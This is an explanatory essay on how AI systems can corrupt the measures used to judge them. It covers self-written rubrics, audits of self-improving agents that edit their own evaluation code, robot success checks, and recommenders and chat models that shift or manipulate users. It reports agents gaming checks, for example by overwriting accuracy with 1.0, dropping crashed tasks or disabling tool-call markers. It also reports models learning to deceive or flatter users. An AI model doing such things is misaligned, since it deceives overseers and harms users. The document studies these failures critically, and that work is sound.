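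EvoLM has a different weakness, because it treats answers from later in training as better. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the weak medical judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. If EvoLM had drawn its pairs from the later part of such a run, it would often have rewarded rubrics for scoring the worse answer higher.

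The argument shows that the loop would miss some errors, but it doesn't rule out improvement, and EvoLM did improve on outside tests. A plausible explanation is that the model's first rubrics left out some of what it had already learned. It could solve the rectangle problem before it learned to put the solution into a criterion. Training of this kind can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it is much less likely to correct a mistake the model makes both when writing and when grading.

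The survey by Chen and colleagues describes rubrics that develop together with a model as "self-sustaining training mechanisms", which need no outside supervision. But it also reports that rubrics written by one model tend to agree with each other while differing greatly from those of other models. A closed loop can measure this internal agreement, but the agreement is evidently a poor guide to quality. On a benchmark of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones raised the accuracy of leading judges by 27% on average. Giving the models more computing time to write rubrics did not close the gap.

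Ding and colleagues came closest to testing the argument directly, by removing the reference rubrics from EvoRubrics. The table shows results for their 4-billion-parameter model. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other scores are percentages.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Preliminary fine-tuning only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
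| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics without a reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| Changing rubrics with a reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

Without the reference rubrics, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the benchmark family it had trained on, but scored below the original model on the other three tests. Part of that fall came from the preliminary fine-tuning, and the scores dropped further during the training that followed. A company that monitored only the HealthBench score would have concluded that the reference rubrics added little benefit.

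Even the HealthBench gain calls for some caution, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation. The model may have partly learned what that judge scores highly. Using a different judge for the evaluation would have been a better check.

Training on the doctors' rubrics alone, however, hurt performance on the other tests about as much as training with no reference, and it helped less on HealthBench, so the results don't show that a fixed outside standard is enough. The best results came from rubrics that could change while staying tied to the reference. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap on FollowBench between 34.5% and 53.9% is large.

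Reference rubrics can have gaps too, so organizations are often better off checking criteria against outcomes. The survey describes a study that compared the parts of a rubric with how often customers later made a purchase. Some parts predicted purchases well, while others had almost no relation to them and diluted the total score. Agreement among the judges could not have revealed this, because judges can apply an irrelevant criterion consistently.

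## Audits of agents that rewrite their own evaluation code

The models in the rubric experiments could change their criteria but not the program that trained them. Some self-improving agents can edit much more. Such an agent consists of a language model, which usually stays fixed, and a harness, the code that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. In a self-improving system, the harness also runs each new version of the agent, scores it, selects versions to build on, records the results and passes them to the next round. In every round, an agent edits some of this code to try to raise the benchmark score.

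An edit to the scoring code can raise an agent's score without improving its work. Suppose an agent solves 31 of 50 test tasks, fails nine and crashes on the other ten, for a score of 62%. One new version handles crashes better and solves 35 tasks, or 70%. Another still solves 31 but leaves crashed tasks out of the average, so it scores 31 out of 40, or 77.5%. Selection by score favors the second version, and its descendants inherit the edit. A reviewer can't judge the edit from the score alone, because it might be a sensible repair if a broken test server caused the crashes.

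A false gain also affects which versions the system develops further. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give an agent with score α a selection weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))),

where m is the average score of the three best agents so far. They then divide this weight by one plus the agent's number of working offspring. If m is 0.70, the honest version has a weight of 0.50 and the inflated one 0.68. With equal numbers of offspring, the system would choose the inflated version as a parent 36% more often. Agents in the *Hyperagents* experiments can't edit the scoring program itself, but the formula shows what a false gain would be worth.

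### How the audit classifies an edit

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the released records of five AI systems for edits to the systems' own evaluation code. Their opening example is a large, mostly harmless change, but two of its lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

Each case has two labels. The first is the part of the process where the fault occurs: execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation to later rounds. The second is the obligation that the edit breaks. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

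| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measure supports the conclusion drawn from it | Scoring answers by length |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | Saving 0.62 as 1.0 |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the required procedure | Rerunning a test until it passes |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading held-out answers |
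| Protected artifacts | Protected files stay intact | Rewriting a test file |
| Provenance | Results carry the right source and version | Giving a new version an old version's score |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | Dropping crashed tasks |

An auditor can assign both labels by comparing the code before and after an edit. Neither label depends on the agent's intent or on whether the edit helped it, so the count can include edits that did not raise the agent's score.

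### How accurate are AI auditors?

Real code changes come without labels, so Wang and colleagues made their own test. They took recorded changes from three of the systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. One edit in each pair breaks an obligation, while the other appears to do the same job in the same place without breaking it. An auditor therefore can't succeed just by distrusting certain files or recognizing the model's style.

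The auditor sees which lines to judge in the classification task (1,765 samples) but has to find the tampered lines itself in the localization task (1,801 samples).

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% |
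| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The last two columns come from the localization task. Training made the small Qwen model flag nearly everything, including four-fifths of harmless edits. It would therefore save reviewers little work as a first screen, which is a use Wang and colleagues suggest for it.

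Luna became the auditor for the real runs because one pass through the localization test cost about $8, compared with $244 for Sol. It was much worse at explaining faults than at finding them. It detected 75% of the tampered edits, named the right obligation for 46%, and named the right part of the process for 40%, or roughly half of those it detected.

The test also covers only the kinds of tampering that Sol wrote, although Sol worked from real examples that people had identified. Luna belongs to the same model family and may associate tampering with the same patterns, so its 74.9% could overstate its performance on real changes.

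### What the auditor found in real runs

Two of the systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and HyperAgents, rewrite their own code. DGM is a coding agent, and HyperAgents extends it to other tasks. In ADAS, a fixed agent writes new agent designs, and AFlow searches for better workflows. ScientistOne, an automated research system, doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents can change their workspaces and shared settings.

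| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues traced each best agent's ancestors and counted the findings still active in its lineage. In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. Some of AFlow's final agents had no findings at all.

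The kinds of finding also differed by system. Luna placed 59% of its HyperAgents findings in evaluation, 30% of its DGM findings in recording, and 42% of its ADAS findings in execution. These shares are only a rough guide because Luna often mislabels the part of the process.

### How many findings could be false alarms?

The 6.3% false-positive rate is per edit, but the headline figures are for whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If each harmless edit independently has a 6.3% chance of being flagged, an iteration with ten of them has about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.937¹⁰). The chance is 62% with 15 edits, close to DGM's rate, and 73% with 20, close to HyperAgents' rate.

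The number of edits also determines how many of the findings are likely to be genuine. Let x be the share of tampered edits in HyperAgents, and suppose each iteration contains ten edits. The average of 0.94 findings then means that Luna flags 9.4% of edits, so

0.749x + 0.063(1 − x) = 0.094,

which gives x ≈ 4.5%. On these assumptions, about 64% of the findings are false alarms. With only five edits per iteration, the same calculation makes 27% of them false.

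The 6.3% figure probably overestimates the false-alarm rate for ordinary edits. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, whereas many real edits just reword a prompt. AFlow had only 0.18 findings per iteration. If each iteration contains more than about three edits, AFlow's false-alarm rate is below 6.3%, even if every finding is wrong.

Independent errors also don't explain the ADAS findings well. At an average of 1.12 findings per iteration, independent errors would lead Luna to flag about 69% of iterations. Luna flagged 84.6%, so the findings are spread more evenly than they would be by chance. The cause could be a real fault that recurs in nearly every version, or an auditor that tends to name one problem whenever it is asked to look for them.

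Some AI judges do tend to report mistakes in successful work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested models on finding mistakes in recorded coding runs. Two GPT-6 models reported a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in eight of ten successful ones. Of two human annotators, one flagged none of those ten and the other flagged one. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 raised fewer false alarms, four and three respectively, but found no mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs. The sample of successful runs is small, and Luna wasn't among the judges. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an auditor's error rate on seeded edits will hold on real ones.

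Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, but the published rates come from Luna's findings without correction for its errors. The rates are best read as how often one model flagged a problem. They also can't be used to rank the systems, because an ADAS iteration that writes a whole agent gives Luna more to flag than a small change to a workflow does.

### Findings without intent

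Even a correct finding doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. For comparison, the monitor in *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robot agents, flagged 194 runs because a log had disappeared. In 104 of them the agent had done nothing to the log, and in most of those the monitor had registered a removal while the computing environment was shutting down after the agent had finished. In the other 90 runs, the agent had deleted the log while tidying its output folder. A missing log still leaves reviewers with less evidence, whatever the reason for it.

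The evidence on persistence is stronger than the evidence on frequency because it depends less on the exact error rate. An edit stays in the code until something removes it, and selection based only on scores doesn't weed out edits that don't lower the score. But the accumulation doesn't show that selection favours tampering. At 0.94 findings per iteration, an agent with six ancestral changes would carry five or six findings even if they had no effect on selection. Removing the flagged edits and retesting the agents would show how much of the agents' success depended on those edits.

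### What the developers reported

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stop a model from inventing tool use. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a command and its result, such as a set of tests that had all passed. To detect this, the researchers inserted markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it had imitated a tool call.

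The best possible score was 2. One version reached 1.67 without cheating. Another reached 2 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The check therefore found no imitations of the markers, but the model still invented tool use. A system that selected versions by score alone would have chosen this one over the version that had partly solved the problem.

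The agent did this without touching the scoring function, which the developers had hidden from it. Cheating was more frequent when they left the function visible, so hiding it seems to help. But a fixed evaluator gives limited protection if the agent writes the records that the evaluator reads. Even here the agent's intent is unclear, because a comment in the edited code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which is how a programmer might describe routine tidying.

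In DGM's main experiments, much of the improvement was real. The best agent developed on one coding benchmark, SWE-bench, solved 28.9% of tasks on a different one, Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An edit that only inflated the SWE-bench score wouldn't have helped on Polyglot. When both agents used the same newer language model, the best agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19.0%. So an agent can have several of the problems the audit found and still be much better than its ancestor.

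The agents in *Hyperagents* also could not edit the evaluator or the test data, or the selection rule in the main experiments. This seems to conflict with the audit, which placed most of its HyperAgents findings in evaluation. A likely explanation is that the agents also wrote evaluation code for their own use. One agent built a tracker that stored every version's score and compared the average of the last five results with the average of the previous five. An error in such a tracker does not change the official score, but it misleads the agent about which of its edits worked.

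Measures that agents write for themselves can also be useful. In a task to predict which research papers a conference would accept, an agent added a check for one-sided predictions. The check caught a version that predicted acceptance for 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

In another task, an AI-designed metric outperformed the obvious one. The agents had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot to raise its torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly taught the robot to stand tall and scored 0.348. The evolved agents usually wrote rewards that taught it to jump, and their median score was 0.372. The scores are comparable because a simulator measured height the same way for both, and the agents couldn't change that measurement.

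Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the selection rule in a separate experiment. Average performance was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the handcrafted rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to let agents control selection.

### A faulty success checker

Software agents can often rely on tests that run the code, but a robot needs sensors and a program that interprets them to decide whether it has, for example, grasped a cup. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* and warn that training can reinforce an error in such a check, which the robot then acts on.

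An automated grasp check can miss failed grasps that its sensors don't detect. An unintentional error like this can slow the robot's learning, because the robot may keep practising grasps that fail.

A checker can look reasonable and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and its checker passes every success and half of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 50 successes and 475 failures, so about 90% of the successes it reports are false. If the robot succeeded half the time, only a third of the reported successes would be false. A checker that an agent writes for itself is therefore least reliable early on, when successes are rare and the agent most needs accurate feedback.

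More specific checks can also miss failures. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a robot system that improves its skills and checks each step of a task. In 202 late attempts at putting tools away, the system failed 26 times, and 24 of those failures passed every step check and showed up only in a test of the finished task.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which draws on 123 rounds of robot skill discovery, explains why such errors compound. The evaluator selects a change that may exploit its weakness, and that change becomes part of the environment for the next round. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that the evaluator's blind spots can grow if the system also revises it using previously selected outputs.

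A system's training results may not reveal the problem. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) includes a simple comparison system that kept every new set of lessons without validating it. By the third generation, its pass rate on training tasks had kept rising, reaching 15 out of 24, but its evaluator score had halved. The lessons had begun to mention particular training tasks and fixed positions.

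*ENPIRE* (2026) takes a more careful approach to real robots. Coding agents build the automatic success check, but they refine it according to human assessment before the robots use it to improve. The developers treat this human effort as needed only once. That may be optimistic. Luo, Bai and colleagues note that grippers wear and calibration drifts as a robot practises, so a check that was accurate at the start can become wrong without anyone editing it.

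## Recommender systems that change the users who judge them

A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products people see, is judged by whether its users click, watch, buy or leave. This behaviour changes more easily than a robot's success check, which can go wrong because a gripper wears out. What users see today affects what they click next month, so the system's recommendations change how its later ones are judged.

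Krueger and colleagues, who named this auto-induced shift, describe two forms of it. Recommendations can change who uses a service, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. They can also change what a particular user wants. For example, people who have already seen a false story tend to find it more believable, and may then be more interested in similar ones.

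Either form can raise a score. Suppose a news app has 1,000 equally active users and predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for half of them and 60% of the time for the other half. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If poor recommendations drive away 300 of the less predictable users, accuracy rises to about 81%, although the app predicts nobody's clicks any better than before.

Such shifts can also be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions wrong, which changes its data. A metric that rewards accurate prediction doesn't distinguish this kind of shift from the news app's, so people have to decide which changes they want.

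### An incentive that ordinary training hid

A recommender can have an incentive to change its users without ever learning to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. A system that optimises only for the next click may never learn that today's recommendations can make users more likely to click next month, in which case the incentive is present but hidden.

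The researchers built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to see when such an incentive shows in a program's behavior. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict.

If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest guessing gives an average squared error of 1 for each, or 2 in total. Guessing just over 0.5 raises the error on one number to about 1.25 and removes the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25. A program fails the test if it learns to make the worse guess so that later rounds are easier.

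In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point in the next round. Training is supposed to make the agent maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows that the agent has learned to give up points now to improve its future circumstances.

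Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes their learning settings. With large populations, the learners often failed, although neither the metric nor the inner training objective had changed. Frequent replacement also made failure more likely.

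One reason is that the outer loop compares learners over a longer period than the inner training does. But failures occurred even when the outer loop made a selection after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now collecting the benefit, so selecting by current score favors agents that cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method, failed for a similar reason in three of five runs without any outer loop, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. A system set up to optimize only its current reward may therefore still act in ways that raise its later reward.

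The researchers tried context swapping as a remedy, rotating learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier soon moves on, and the next learner gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some cases with small populations and frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

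The same remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, putting an article at the top always increases a user's interest in similar articles, and how much the top article interests users affects how often they return. Population-based training raised the accuracy of click predictions faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the incentive.

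Context swapping did not reduce the shift in this simulation, perhaps partly because changes in the simulated users accumulate, while the effect of an action in the unit tests lasts one round. The method also assumes that the copies do not influence each other, which would be hard to arrange with real readers because they talk and share articles.

Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their simulation, so the simulation can't show whether real readers change in this way. It does show that changing the training procedure can increase the shift even when the metric stays the same.

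### Comparing drift with "safe shifts"

Almost anything people see can affect their tastes, so banning all influence would rule out every recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that before deploying a system, designers estimate how it would shift users' preferences and compare that with "safe shifts", changes they have some reason to trust.

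They use two reference points. One is the preferences that users had at the start, and the other is the preferences they would develop with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. If x is the item a user picks, u is the user's preferences at that moment and u_safe is one of the reference preferences, the distance is

D = Σ (x·u − x·u_safe),

summed over time and averaged over possible outcomes. The product x·u is large when an item matches the preferences. A video with a value of 0.9 to a user now, but only 0.2 to the person that user would have been with a random feed, adds 0.7 to the distance.

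The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Some preferences made users more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The researchers compared a short-horizon policy, which maximized immediate engagement, with a long-horizon policy, which maximized engagement over a series of interactions. Both pushed users towards the same region of preferences, but the long-horizon policy pushed much harder. With a random feed, users' preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

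The table shows how much users valued the chosen items under each set of preferences. The penalized policies were trained to score well under all three sets.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
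| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy is the best of the four when judged only by users' current preferences. When judged by the sum, it is 35% worse than the short-horizon policy, which is 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon policy. A company that measured only engagement would therefore choose the system that ranks last in the safe-shift comparison.

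The size of the penalized policy's lead means less than it seems to, because its training objective gave equal weight to the same three scores that make up the sum, so it was likely to do well. The penalty also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that sells advertising would probably object.

Real companies can't read their users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. When they trained policies with this model, the penalized policy scored higher than the ordinary one on both the model's estimates and the true preferences. But the model estimated the ordinary policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36, so it greatly understated the problem with that policy.

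Using people's initial preferences as the reference point risks the lock-in described earlier, and a random feed is not a natural environment. Carroll and colleagues present safe shifts as a cautious warning signal that will sometimes flag harmless changes. They also say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, so drift was part of the design, as it was in the news simulation.

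### Does a feed narrow people's choices?

Later simulations start from real purchases and listening histories, but their findings depend on how researchers analyze the results. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* and concluded that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on fewer items.

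Four months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) called the apparent rise in individual diversity illusory in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They added music data from Last.fm and followed users over time. When they fixed how often people follow recommendations, individual diversity fell over time with every recommender they tried. People who often follow recommendations may still end a simulation with more varied choices than people who rarely do.

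Both patterns can hold at once. If frequent followers start with more diverse choices, they can still have more diverse choices after everyone's have narrowed. An organization would see a benefit if it compared heavy and light users on a single date, but a decline if it tracked the same users for a year.

This model also has some narrowing built in. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the options are items they have often chosen before, 40% are items popular with everyone, and 20% are items new to them. Real people may explore more or less than this.

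### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Field experiments observe how real users behave instead of relying on invented rules of behaviour. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use by showing short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed the results for 200,000 users.

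The platform randomly assigned users to a treatment or a control group. For each user in the treatment group, its software slightly raised the ranking scores of the reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the platform had stopped promoting the clips.

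Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the reminders. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and had rarely shown them any, so it had little chance to correct its estimate. After the reminders gave it new data, it recommended more videos from categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content, such as games and anime, and fewer from many unrelated ones.

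The random assignment is convincing evidence that the campaign raised usage, but the explanation is less certain. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose only from about 2.03% of recommendations to 2.06%, a relative increase of 1.46%. That seems a small change to produce almost 15% more late-night use. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in nearly every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the system got better at choosing videos within each category, though they can't rule out that the celebrities increased users' general attachment to the platform.

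They also expected the effect to be greatest for users whose feeds had previously contained a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

The experiment did not measure users' preferences or well-being. Viewing records could look the same whether a recommender discovered an existing taste or created a new one. They also do not show whether people were glad to have found the videos or regretted the lost sleep. Although the health campaign failed, it was a success by usage, which the platform treats as its central business metric.

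### What users click and what they say they want

Surveys can reveal a difference between engagement and what people want if they ask about particular posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 users of Twitter, now X. Participants rated the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets appeared in random order, and participants were not told which feed each came from.

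Overall, users liked the tweets from the engagement-based feed slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets expressed much more anger, and across all topics the ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a misleading measure of what users thought of the feed's political content.

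The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about 20 per person, by users' own ratings. It contained less anger and less partisan content, mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. With so few tweets per person, there may not have been many civil ones from opponents to include. Still, ranking by what people say they want does not guarantee a feed that is good for public debate.

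Milli and colleagues measured each feed at one point in time, so they could not tell whether the ranking had changed users. Their supposedly neutral baseline, the chronological feed, may also contain some of the algorithm's effects, because it shows posts from the accounts people follow, and over several years an engagement-based feed can influence which accounts those are.

### Did the feed change people's views?

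*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) gives the best evidence on that point because it measured people's attitudes as well as what they saw. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

Among people who previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved a combined measure of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change detectably.

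Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, since this part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest the reason is that the algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and people generally keep following such accounts after it is switched off. If users who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm had then switched back, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than users who had stayed on the chronological feed.

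An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching off the algorithm, but the algorithm may have already changed users in ways that persisted after it was switched off. An organization that turns off a recommender for a few weeks and sees no difference therefore can't conclude that the recommender never changed anybody.

The asymmetry may have another explanation. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose deliberately, and people who make that choice may respond differently to the algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but could not adjust for personality. The effects were also measured on only one platform, during one summer.

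The study also does not demonstrate the whole loop, in which the change in users' views itself raises the recommender's score. Engagement rose and attitudes shifted, but engagement may have risen simply because the algorithm selected more popular posts.

### How YouTube and Facebook changed their metrics

YouTube and Facebook have each replaced a main metric after deciding that it no longer served their goals. In both cases, people proposed the new metric and the company expected an old measure to fall.

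YouTube used to rank videos largely by views, which gave a video with a misleading thumbnail as much credit as a good one. According to John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Cristos Goodrow, an engineering leader at YouTube, argued in 2011 that the company should optimize for watch time instead. YouTube made the change in 2012. Goodrow later wrote on the company's blog that views immediately fell by 20%, which YouTube accepted because it believed viewers were getting more value.

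Watch time can include hours that viewers later consider wasted, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer surveys, it also trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. The surveys are a useful check on watch time, but the people who answer them have also been watching recommended videos, which may have influenced their ratings. Most of this account comes from YouTube itself, so it is weak evidence of how well the changes worked.

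In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. He expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, a post earned one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with four long, angry comments would score 120, more than a post with 100 likes.

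Publishers and political parties adapted to the new ranking. The documents describe a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's staff learned of such effects from conversations with parties, complaints by publishers and research on what people were sharing. The interaction score could not have revealed them, because angry arguments raised it just as friendly conversations did.

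Conversations with political parties can't establish how much of the anger the metric caused, since politics was becoming more hostile for other reasons too. A later change is more informative. The Washington Post reported that Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020, and that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were no less active. So at least one of the harmful weights had apparently brought the company little benefit.

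At both companies, the new metric affected users indirectly, by leading creators and publishers to change what they produced and therefore what the recommender could choose from. A trial that gives the new ranking to a small share of users would probably miss much of this effect, because creators have little reason to adapt until the ranking affects most of their audience.

### Chat models trained on user feedback

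Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that training on human feedback raises the same problem, because a system could improve its score by making people easier to please. That concern has since become practical with chatbots, because users can give an answer a thumbs-up and developers can train the next version on those ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and co-authors tested whether language models trained on user feedback learn to manipulate users. They trained models on simulated users' ratings in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models learned to encourage harmful choices or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them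 while behaving well with everyone else.

Such targeting is hard to detect by sampling. If a model manipulates 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-thirds chance of seeing none of the affected ones (0.98²⁰). Adding safety training or filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The researchers chose which simulated users would be vulnerable, so the result shows what training can exploit but doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable. The models tested are also old by now.

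In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

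OpenAI had made several changes at once, so this case does not isolate the effect of user feedback. There is also no sign that users had changed, only that the model had become better at pleasing them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and co-authors, comes closer to showing a change in the users. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and said they would be more willing to use the model again. The experiments tested only short conversations, and the effects of months of use could be larger or smaller.

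### Why changing users differs from proposing a KPI

The simulations and the field studies both show that the effects of a temporary exposure can outlast it. Simulated interests keep drifting, late-night viewing stayed higher for weeks after the sleep reminders, and X users who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed different accounts. In each case, anyone who makes a comparison after the change can mistake altered behaviour for a neutral starting point.

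The simulations and field studies disagree about the size of the effects. Simulated populations can collapse into a single type of user, whereas seven weeks of X's algorithm moved political views by about an eighth of a standard deviation and did not change party identification. The simulations also contain an incentive that their designers can inspect, but none of the field studies establishes that a recommender raised its score by changing its users.

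A recommender that shifts its users differs from a support agent that proposes a KPI because it changes the environment rather than the evaluator. Managers can reject the agent's proposal, but a recommender's users rarely receive one, and no single day's feed looks like a decision to change them.

The two problems also differ in how they can be checked afterward. The support company can apply the old and new KPIs to the same tickets and phone some of the silent customers. A platform can't go back and show last year's users a different feed to find out what they would have wanted today, so it needs to set aside a comparison group before the change begins. Even that group may be affected if its data and other users' data train the same model.

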